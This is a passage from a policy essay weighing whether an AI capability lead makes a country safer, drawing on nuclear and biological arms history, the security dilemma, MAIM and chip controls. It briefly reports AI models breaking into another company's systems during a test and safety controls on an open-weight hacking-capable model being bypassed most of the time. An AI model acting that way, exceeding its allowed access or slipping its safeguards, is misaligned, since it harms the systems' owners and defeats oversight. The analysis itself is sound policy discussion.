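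OpenAI could at least watch its customers and refuse dangerous requests. For defenders, the more important date was when a comparable model would arrive with safeguards that anyone could remove. On June 2, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai was holding back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls.

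The controls achieved little. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. They conclude that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in attackers' hands. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, on a test of attacks against Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

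The head start therefore lasted roughly five months, though America remained ahead. By August Anthropic had Mythos 5, which scored 78.0% on a test of turning flaws into attacks, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3, according to Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 about half a year behind the closed frontier. Even if a country keeps a half-year lead indefinitely, it has only half a year to prepare for each new danger.

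### Who outside the programme benefited

A repaired browser protects everyone who installs the update. Firefox users in China gained as much from Mozilla's work as those in the United States, although the Chinese government had no access to Mythos Preview. Repairs to open-source code likewise protect the companies and ministries everywhere that build it into their systems. So the lead made Americans more secure, but through repairs that rival countries could also use.

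Organisations that write their own software got less. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need tools this good. Even after the programme expanded in June, most had to use weaker public models or wait. Some then turned to the open-weight models that worried Anthropic. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* reports that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that a Chinese open-weight model had found 93% of planted flaws in each run, more than any of five American models. One vendor ran the test, which included no Anthropic models.

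Bruce Schneier, a security expert, distrusts the whole account. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the programme a "fantastic PR move" and complains that Anthropic withholds the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's later results count against that denial, at least for carrying out whole attacks. His complaint about secrecy is much stronger for the 10,000 flaws than for Firefox, because Mozilla published its figures and a sample of the bugs.

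The main problem with using Glasswing to argue against restraint is that Glasswing was itself a limit on release. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, America's lead in model capability would have been the same, but attackers would have had the model on the same day as Mozilla. The defensive benefit came from both having the lead and restricting access to the model.

### The security dilemma

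So far the rivals have only tried to catch up, but they may also respond to a lead as a threat. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, it makes others less secure, and they respond in kind. Both sides can end up worse off even if neither wanted a conflict.

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. If attacking is easier, a state gains by striking first and cannot feel secure with forces merely equal to its neighbour's. If states can tell the two kinds of preparation apart, a peaceful state can buy fortifications without alarming its neighbours.

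| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell the two apart** | The most dangerous case: even peaceful states arm and fear a first strike | States alarm one another, but each can protect itself without threatening the rest much |
| **States can tell the two apart** | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but an aggressor may still attack | The safest case |

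For hacking, the first variable depends on how quickly people repair flaws. A defender can search its own code first, and one repair protects every user who installs it. Earlier security work also helps. In Mozilla's records, Mythos Preview repeatedly tried an escape route that an earlier design change had closed. But publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. Kumari reports that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned public information about known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. A company that updates its software within hours may benefit more than its attackers do, but a hospital that takes months almost certainly won't.

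Data centres are also targets, and the Iranian strikes suggest that they are easier to attack than to defend. A state that relies heavily on a few large clusters has some reason to fear a first strike against them.

AI compute does badly on the second variable, because satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether its chips are being used to serve a chatbot, design a drug or plan an attack. Even the defensive use of Mythos Preview looked threatening from outside, because a tool that finds software flaws for repair can also find them for attack. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who reacted to the repair programme by writing that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had acquired a machine gun.

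This puts frontier compute close to Jervis's most dangerous case, though some measures are easier to recognise as defensive. Publishing software fixes and protecting model weights from theft threaten nobody. Seeking the "overwhelming" advantage described in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 is more alarming. In that scenario, the advantage deters aggression and gives the United States leverage to win China's cooperation, but Chinese officials could easily read that as a plan to coerce them.

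Anthropic would reply that the Chinese government already uses AI to hack foreign companies and repress its own people, so American restraint would not make it behave better. This is a serious objection, because the security dilemma explains conflict between states that mainly want security, and a state that wants to dominate others is a different problem. But even an aggressive rival reacts to what its opponent does. Rhodium Group expects Beijing to use its control of critical materials against the US if Washington tightens controls further, and any estimate of what a larger lead would gain should include the resulting losses. Rhodium also thinks that both governments' fear of uncontrolled hacking is pushing them towards common rules for releasing models, so an arms race is not the only possible reaction.

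### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, described a more drastic reaction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that if one state came close to building superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, its rivals would have a strong reason to stop it first. The state could dominate them if the project worked, and everybody might suffer if the developers lost control of the system.

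Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin with spying and covert interference in a training run. If that failed, it could hack the power supply or the cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. They thought the great powers were already more or less in this position, and advised governments to stabilise it by telling one another what would provoke an attack, building large data centres away from cities and accepting some inspection.

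If they are right, a lead improves security only up to a point, because rivals would have the strongest reason to attack a country that looked close to decisive superiority. Clancy and Naugle also expect an AI arms race to tempt each side to damage the other's electricity, water supplies or chips, and they cite the Iranian strikes as an example. Those strikes were part of an ordinary war, however, so they are weak evidence of whether a state would attack to prevent superintelligence.

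The comparison with nuclear weapons has several weaknesses. Nuclear deterrence relies on threats to punish an attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else, while MAIM relies on threats to act against research, which advances gradually and largely out of sight. Satellite photographs don't show a better algorithm, so a government might act too late or attack a project that was nowhere near success.

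Sabotage might also fail. A developer that kept copies of its weights and code elsewhere could resume after a delay, and the attack would encourage it to hide and disperse its next cluster. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the war that the attacker hoped to avoid, so a threat to do so may not be believable.

A defender of MAIM can answer that sabotage doesn't have to be certain. The risk of losing months of work and billions of dollars of equipment might discourage a country from recklessly rushing ahead, and hacking is less likely than bombing to start a war. Some deterrence is therefore plausible, but a stable balance would require each side to know roughly how far the other had got, and neither reliably does. MAIM is more convincing as a warning about what a bid for dominance could provoke than as a plan for keeping the peace.

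### Having enough and having more

Much of the security that compute offers doesn't require a lead. A ministry needs enough compute to run a model if a foreign supplier cuts it off, and a browser maker such as Mozilla needs enough to search its own code. These needs depend mostly on the size of the task. If China doubled its compute, Mozilla would have more reason to hurry, but its work wouldn't need more chips.

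Trailing models are often good enough for such jobs, and for military work. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, tried open-weight models on simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks. These models were behind the frontier but often still capable enough to cause concern, and the team concluded that models "well short of the frontier" would have military and intelligence uses. A small ally can therefore gain a good deal without a lead in AI. For the same reason, an American lead does not keep useful military AI away from China.

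Having more compute than a rival matters when the outcome depends on who acts first or who can do the most at once. One example is finding a security flaw before an attacker does. A drone war could be another, if both sides have thousands of drones to direct. The largest case would be AI research that speeds itself up, turning a small lead into a decisive one. In these contests, a country can have plenty of compute for its own purposes and still lose. Even then, it is unclear how much a larger lead helps. With nuclear weapons, statistical studies disagree about whether the state with more warheads does better in a crisis.

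Opponents of a limit on AI often argue that a country needs more computing capacity than its rivals, but support this with examples that only require enough capacity, such as protecting a hospital from hackers. A cap on the largest training runs would not affect that work, though it could shorten America's lead over China by some months. Whether that made the country less secure would depend on which contest with China those months would have decided.

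## What nuclear and biological weapons show about capability and restraint

Nobody has long-run data on whether AI makes a country more secure, because governments have been building compute for that purpose for only a few years. Political scientists have studied nuclear weapons for decades, and have measured whether a state gains from having more of them than its rival, or simply from being able to build them. Historians can also check whether governments were right about their rivals when they chose or rejected restraint.

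### Whether the larger arsenal wins

In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two studies that seemed to contradict each other. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) argued that having more nuclear weapons than its opponent helps a state win a crisis, even if the opponent could retaliate after a nuclear attack. In his theory, a crisis is a contest in taking risks that ends when one side backs down. The better-armed state expects to suffer somewhat less in a nuclear war, so it can tolerate a higher risk of one and hold out longer.

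Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, from the Korean War to the standoff after the 2001 attack on India's parliament. He divided them into 52 observations, each pairing one participant with one opponent. States with the larger arsenal achieved their basic goals 53% of the time, compared with 15% for states with the smaller arsenal. The relationship held when he controlled for conventional forces.

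Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 "compellent" threats, in which one state threatens force unless another changes the status quo. Nuclear-armed states got their way 20% of the time and other states more than 30%. Sechser and Fuhrmann use Pakistan to explain why. Pakistan could not use nuclear weapons to take Kashmir without ruining it. It could threaten New Delhi instead, but India would have good reason to doubt the threat, because carrying it out would do Pakistan enormous harm and Pakistan has lived without Kashmir for decades.

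The two studies partly address different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare nuclear states with all other states, while Kroenig compares nuclear states with one another. Kroenig also counts cases in which a state only prevented something, such as the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, which he treats as an American victory over China although the United States was defending the status quo. Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, replies that the distinction between defending and changing the status quo is often hard to draw. Which of the two Washington was doing in the Cuban missile crisis depends on whether the status quo is taken to be the situation before or after the Soviet missiles arrived.

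Whether the 20 crises on Sechser and Fuhrmann's list support Kroenig depends on two cases. The better-armed side won ten, the side with fewer weapons won two, and eight had no winner. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare ten wins in 20 to a coin toss. But if the 12 decided crises were coin tosses, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would happen about 4% of the time, which seems to support Kroenig. However, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, note that in the Congo crisis of 1964 the United States made no demand and the Soviet Union conceded nothing. Without the Congo and Taiwan cases, the split is eight to two, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

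Sechser and Fuhrmann also object that Kroenig ignores alliances. The Soviet Union prevailed over the United States and its allies in the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961, yet his method counts the crisis as several observations in which the state with more nuclear weapons won, because the Soviet arsenal was larger than Britain's or France's. When Sechser and Fuhrmann include allies' weapons, the effect of superiority disappears. Kroenig answers that allies do not always act together, as in the Suez crisis of 1956, and that his main results hold if he removes states with a nuclear-armed protector. Any study of AI would face a similar problem, since Britain's position relative to China depends on whether Washington lets Britain use American models.

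Sechser and Fuhrmann's data have problems too. Kroenig notes that in some of their statistical models, states with weaker conventional forces make more successful threats, which he considers absurd. One possible reason is that weak states make threats only when they expect to win. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser argue that both sides of the debate neglect how states choose which crises to enter. If states can foresee a crisis and stay out of it, those that do enter will be fairly evenly matched, and the size of their arsenals will not predict the winner. Arsenals should matter more when a threat surprises its target.

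Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, distrust counting crises as evidence, because each crisis depended on particular leaders and accidents. They argue from declassified records that leaders facing nuclear war found superiority irrelevant or even dangerous. In their view, a state needs enough weapons to retaliate after any attack, and additional ones mainly provoke its rivals. But their argument concerns attacks on a state's own territory, and they accept that protecting allies is harder.

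*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that findings on nuclear superiority vary so much because crises work in different ways. The evidence does not show that superiority is useless, but its effect is hard to find even with the most destructive weapons ever built. Nuclear history therefore does not support the claim that a lead in AI will make rivals back down.

### Being able to build a bomb without building one

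Nuclear latency is a closer parallel to general-purpose compute. A country has it when it could build a nuclear weapon but has not. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for a bomb, much as a commercial data centre could run military AI. Enriching uranium for a bomb, or extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, is the hardest part of making a weapon.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach (2015) identified 241 such plants in 31 countries, ten of which went on to build nuclear weapons. Comparing pairs of states in every year from 1945 to 2000, they found that a state with a plant but no bomb was nearly 40% less likely to be the target of a military dispute, other measured factors being equal. However, they counted even small laboratory plants and described the result only as a correlation. Some states with a plant but no bomb, such as Japan and the Netherlands,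 also have a nuclear-armed ally, which may deter attackers more than the plants do.

In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), however, Mehta and Whitlark found no sign that latency protected a state from attack. Latent states were also more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves. The study used a different research design from Fuhrmann and Tkach's and looked only at violent disputes, leaving out the threats and displays of force that Fuhrmann and Tkach included.

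Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024) may explain part of the disagreement. It distinguishes countries content to stop short of a bomb from countries racing to build one. Fuhrmann compared rivals' voting at the United Nations before and after one of them acquired a sensitive nuclear plant, using similar pairs of rivals as a control group. If the country with the new plant showed restraint, the rivals' votes became 8–12% more alike for at least six years. If it was racing for a bomb, their votes became 10–32% less alike. Countries that had the capacity to build a bomb but showed restraint also had fewer crises, while those racing for one risked preventive attack.

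UN votes are a rather indirect measure of security, and "restraint" is partly a judgement about intentions that rivals may not share. Researchers also disagree about how close to a bomb a state should be. According to a theory of nuclear bargaining in work published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), there is a "sweet spot", because a state too far from a bomb cannot credibly threaten to build one, while a state too close has trouble convincing others that it will stop. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, thinks closer is generally better for deterrence, as long as others believe in the state's restraint.

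Iran shows what can happen when adversaries doubt a country's nuclear restraint. Former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said in 2005 that attacking Iran would be foolhardy once it had mastered the nuclear fuel cycle. In April 2025 Fuhrmann judged that Iran had the necessary technology but that American and Israeli officials suspected it of wanting a bomb. Two months later, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026), Fuhrmann still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan well placed to benefit from latency, the ability to build nuclear weapons without having done so.

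If compute works the same way, a country might gain more security from a large stock of chips by also accepting visible limits on their use. But a government would find it much harder to prove that it was keeping a promise not to use its chips for offensive hacking than Japan does to prove that it has no bomb programme, because inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium.

### Arms races and war

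Arms build-ups are usually defended on the grounds that strength deters attack, but the security dilemma implies that they can lead to war. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison tested these ideas in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005). Most earlier studies examined disputes already under way, so they could not show whether an arms race had prevented others from starting. Gibler and his colleagues instead studied pairs of states that were rivals at some time between 1816 and 1993, and counted an arms race when both rivals increased military spending or personnel by at least 8% a year for three years in a row.

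Rivals in an arms race were more likely to have a military dispute and to go to war. This counts against the idea that mutual build-ups usually keep the peace, but it doesn't prove that they cause wars, since states also arm because they expect to fight. Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl found in 2011 that the link was stronger in rivalries that had lasted a long time.

The definition would also exclude most of what people call the AI race, because private spending on data centres is not military spending. A commercial build-up may alarm a rival less than a military one of the same size, but it may be harder to stop, because the companies have customers to serve regardless of what the two governments agree.

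### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The next month, a committee advising President Dwight Eisenhower warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground and urged a large increase in spending. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged such fears by boasting about his missile production. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

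The missile gap favoured the United States. By September 1961, American intelligence had used photographs from the first spy satellites to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was probably about four. The United States already had several dozen long-range missiles on land and more on submarines. It also had a much larger bomber force than the Soviet Union.

Eisenhower had refused the biggest increases, partly because secret U-2 spy flights had found few Soviet missile sites. His restraint does not seem to have made the country less safe, though it hurt his party, since he could not reveal the flights to defend himself. Kennedy's government learned in its first year how few missiles the Soviets had, but still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, said in 1967 that with better information about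 Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal.

Historians generally think that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to offset the American nuclear advantage. If so, the build-up prompted by fear of an imaginary Soviet lead contributed to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

Governments can also underestimate a rival, as American estimates in the later 1960s repeatedly did when predicting how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. The missile gap is therefore a reason to demand good evidence about a rival before building up to counter it, but it does not justify assuming that the rival is always behind. Analysts can count Chinese chips better than anyone could count Soviet missiles in 1958, but Epoch AI's highest estimate of the number of smuggled chips is still more than five times its lowest.

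### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, several years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely. Some American scientists and officials responded by calling for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a weapon that could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, for their opinion.

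In October they unanimously opposed a crash programme. Six of the eight who signed opinions wanted the United States never to build the weapon. They accepted that the Soviet Union might build one anyway, but argued that this would not make the United States less secure, because the country could answer an attack just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to make American restraint conditional and proposed asking other countries for the same pledge. They thought the United States could detect a violation because a test would be hard to hide.

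President Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950, after his advisers told him, correctly, that the Soviet Union could build one too. Soviet scientists were already working on thermonuclear weapons, and Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers, later wrote that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a weakness. But the American design under debate would not have worked. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a practical one in 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon, partly powered by fusion, in 1953 and a comparable two-stage bomb in November 1955.

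No one can know what would have happened if Truman had accepted the advice. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited and, if the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb, built its own without serious danger in the meantime. The United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons in 1953, compared with roughly 100 for the Soviet Union, and in 1952 it had tested an ordinary fission bomb about 30 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima.

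York wrote with hindsight and favoured arms control, but the figures support his view of the military balance. Even so, a Soviet monopoly on hydrogen bombs, even for a year or two, might have frightened America's allies and tempted Stalin's successors to take risks. The United States could probably have held back safely, but only because it already had another weapon that could do much the same job. Its restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme.

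### The end of the American germ weapons programme

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The country destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Nixon's advisers considered the weapons slow and unpredictable, and believed that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon did not make his decision conditional on Soviet behaviour.

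The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but did not learn the full scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

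This is strong evidence that a rival may cheat on a limit when nobody can check compliance, because the convention has no inspection system. Soviet officials also seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating, so even a sincere American renunciation did not reassure them.

Yet the cheating did little harm to the United States. The Soviet Union is not known to have used its biological weapons to attack or coerce Americans. The danger was still real, because Soviet scientists worked on antibiotic-resistant strains that American doctors would have been poorly prepared to treat. But keeping a stock of anthrax would not have helped the United States treat victims. The country needed better intelligence, vaccines and drugs, all of which it could pursue after renouncing biological weapons.

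How much a country loses by giving up an AI system depends on whether something else can do that system's job. Nuclear weapons could still deter a germ attack after Nixon renounced biological weapons, but they can't find flaws in a hospital's software. A country that renounced AI for repairing software while its rivals used AI to attack its software would lose much more than the United States did. It would lose less by renouncing AI for designing pathogens, because it doesn't need that AI to develop vaccines.

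### Two readings of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons, but they promised to work towards disarmament. The others agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and in return they received help with peaceful nuclear technology. Sebastian Mallaby, Demis Hassabis's biographer, has called for an equivalent treaty for AI.

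Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that the nuclear treaty's record is the main reason not to copy it. Four more countries have acquired the bomb since the treaty, and politicians in South Korea and Japan now discuss nuclear weapons openly. In its account, most of America's allies stayed non-nuclear because they trusted the United States to defend them, and Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain.

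On a favourable reading, the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them now. South Africa built six bombs but gave them up before joining the treaty. Of the four nuclear-armed countries that the treaty does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and Israel probably had a bomb before the treaty existed. The fourth, North Korea, is the only country to have joined the treaty, left it and tested a weapon.

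Members mostly kept their promise, but perhaps only because countries with no interest in a bomb were the most willing to sign. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their correction depends on measuring how much a country wanted a bomb in the first place, which is difficult.

American protection and the Non-Proliferation Treaty also worked together. In the 1970s the United States used its influence as South Korea's protector to push the country to ratify the treaty. The treaty gave inspectors access and American diplomats a rule to insist on, while the alliance gave South Korea a reason to comply. The sceptics are right that the treaty would have achieved much less on its own, but it probably did slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

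It would be harder to persuade countries to accept the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain for AI. A direct copy would let the United States and China keep frontier models while every other country promised not to train them. After losing access to Fable in June 2026, America's allies would surely want a guaranteed supply in return. Such a treaty would also not stop the race between the United States and China, just as the original did not stop the nuclear powers from building thousands more warheads.

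### Where the comparison breaks down

Governments owned the nuclear and biological weapons in these cases, so Nixon could end a programme by giving an order. Companies own most AI compute, so a government that wants to limit it usually needs a law or a licensing system, and the companies can lobby against either. Companies can also restrain themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but a competitor may then release something similar.

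AI also has far more civilian uses. Few Americans outside the laboratories noticed when the country stopped making anthrax, but a halt to data centres would affect businesses and hospitals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty preserved civilian uses by allowing nuclear power under inspection. A limit on the largest training runs would similarly leave existing models in use, although the line between civilian and military work is less clear for a chatbot than for reactor fuel.

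The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb could rely on the existing stockpile because a bomb that could destroy a city in 1949 could still do so ten years later. An AI model that can defend a network this year may not be able to next year if attackers have better models. Restraint may therefore become riskier the longer it lasts, unless rivals slow down too. Rapid change also makes a lead less valuable, as the short head start from Mythos Preview showed.

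The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be how easily AI can be copied. Spies gave the Soviet Union the design of the American atomic bomb, but Soviet factories still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who steals an AI model needs only enough chips to run it. The Free Beacon reports that Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites, and concludes that it is too late for a treaty to keep such tools from spreading. That is true of models already in circulation, but training future frontier models will still require large numbers of scarce, advanced chips. A limit modelled on nuclear controls would therefore have to apply before training finishes and there are weights to copy.

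## Whether limits would hand the lead to a rival

People who oppose a limit on AI usually predict that it would slow their own country while its rivals carried on. This prediction combines the second premise of the argument against restraint, that the limit would reduce capacity, with the third, that rivals would not limit themselves. How much of its lead the country would lose depends on what the limit slows and how much of the rivals' progress comes from following the leader.

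### What AI company staff and Amodei asked for

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing frontier AI development. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the text in his newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

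The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted to be able to do so later, with a third party's support. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. About 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

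The statement's signatories accept much of the third premise, describing every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likewise reports that company leaders increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary, but that no company can go first without losing too much. One OpenAI signatory noted that companies may also break antitrust law if they agree among themselves to slow down. A government can solve this problem at home by imposing the same rule on every company, but nobody can impose a rule on both the United States and China.

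Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted companies to slow the improvement of their models without stopping training, and proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

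Until there is such an agreement, Amodei thinks, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If they slowed by more, he writes in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". Amodei therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists his conditions, which include selling China no advanced AI chips, cracking down on smuggling and preventing unauthorised distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds restrictions on chipmaking equipment. In a second essay on November 30, Amodei also asked Washington to stop people in China from remotely using data centres outside the country, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση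 μοντέλων* (2026).

His figures are hard to reconcile. He wrote in September that an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to 12 months. Even if America used up its whole lead, it would barely gain one year, the low end of what he wants, so either the lead has to grow or China has to slow down too.

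Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presses this objection in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown, so the United States probably needs a deal with China. Amodei still rejects a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

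The measures in the second essay would slow AI development by less than the present lead. Amodei wants a law barring companies from using a much more capable new model to improve later ones during its first 60 to 90 days. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's group expects the postponement to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. These estimated delays are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. The longest, five months, would use up most of a six-month lead.

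### How far behind China is

Most estimates put China about half a year behind the United States in AI. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a gap of six and a half months across dozens of tests. The two governments' testing centres found similar gaps in 2026. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* says the gap has shrunk to two or three months but doesn't explain how it got this figure, so its estimate deserves less weight.

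The gap between American and Chinese models varies by task. According to Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race*, Z.ai reported scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding and confirming software flaws. Mythos 5 remained well ahead at turning such flaws into attacks.

These estimates mostly compare released models. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. But there are signs that Chinese companies also hold some models back, so the true lead could be five or nine months.

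China would probably be much further behind without American models to learn from. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that the Chinese rent abroad. On past trends, this should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks Chinese labs close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. ChinaTalk suspects that China gains even more by following, because its labs can also wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less.

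If that is right, an American slowdown would slow China too, because China would have fewer new models to copy and fewer proven techniques to borrow. It could still close the gap for a while by catching up with existing models and techniques, but after that it would have to advance the frontier with its own, much smaller stock of chips.

Nobody has said how large a lead America would need before it could slow down. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead first, and none had a clear answer. If every lead is judged too small, America can never slow down, however far ahead it is. Qian thinks that fears about China's other advantages keep raising the lead people say is needed. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't make up for a lack of chips. As for talent, of 100 Chinese-origin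 AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025.

Qian's argument is convincing for frontier research, which pacing would slow. It is less convincing for factories and drones, where China has real advantages, but an American slowdown at the frontier would not make China better at building drones.

### How well chip controls work

The American lead in compute depends heavily on controls on the sale of chips and the machines that make them. The Council on Foreign Relations compared the published plans of Nvidia and Huawei and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, a gap that would grow to 17 times by 2027. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* therefore forecasts that SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker,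 will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028.

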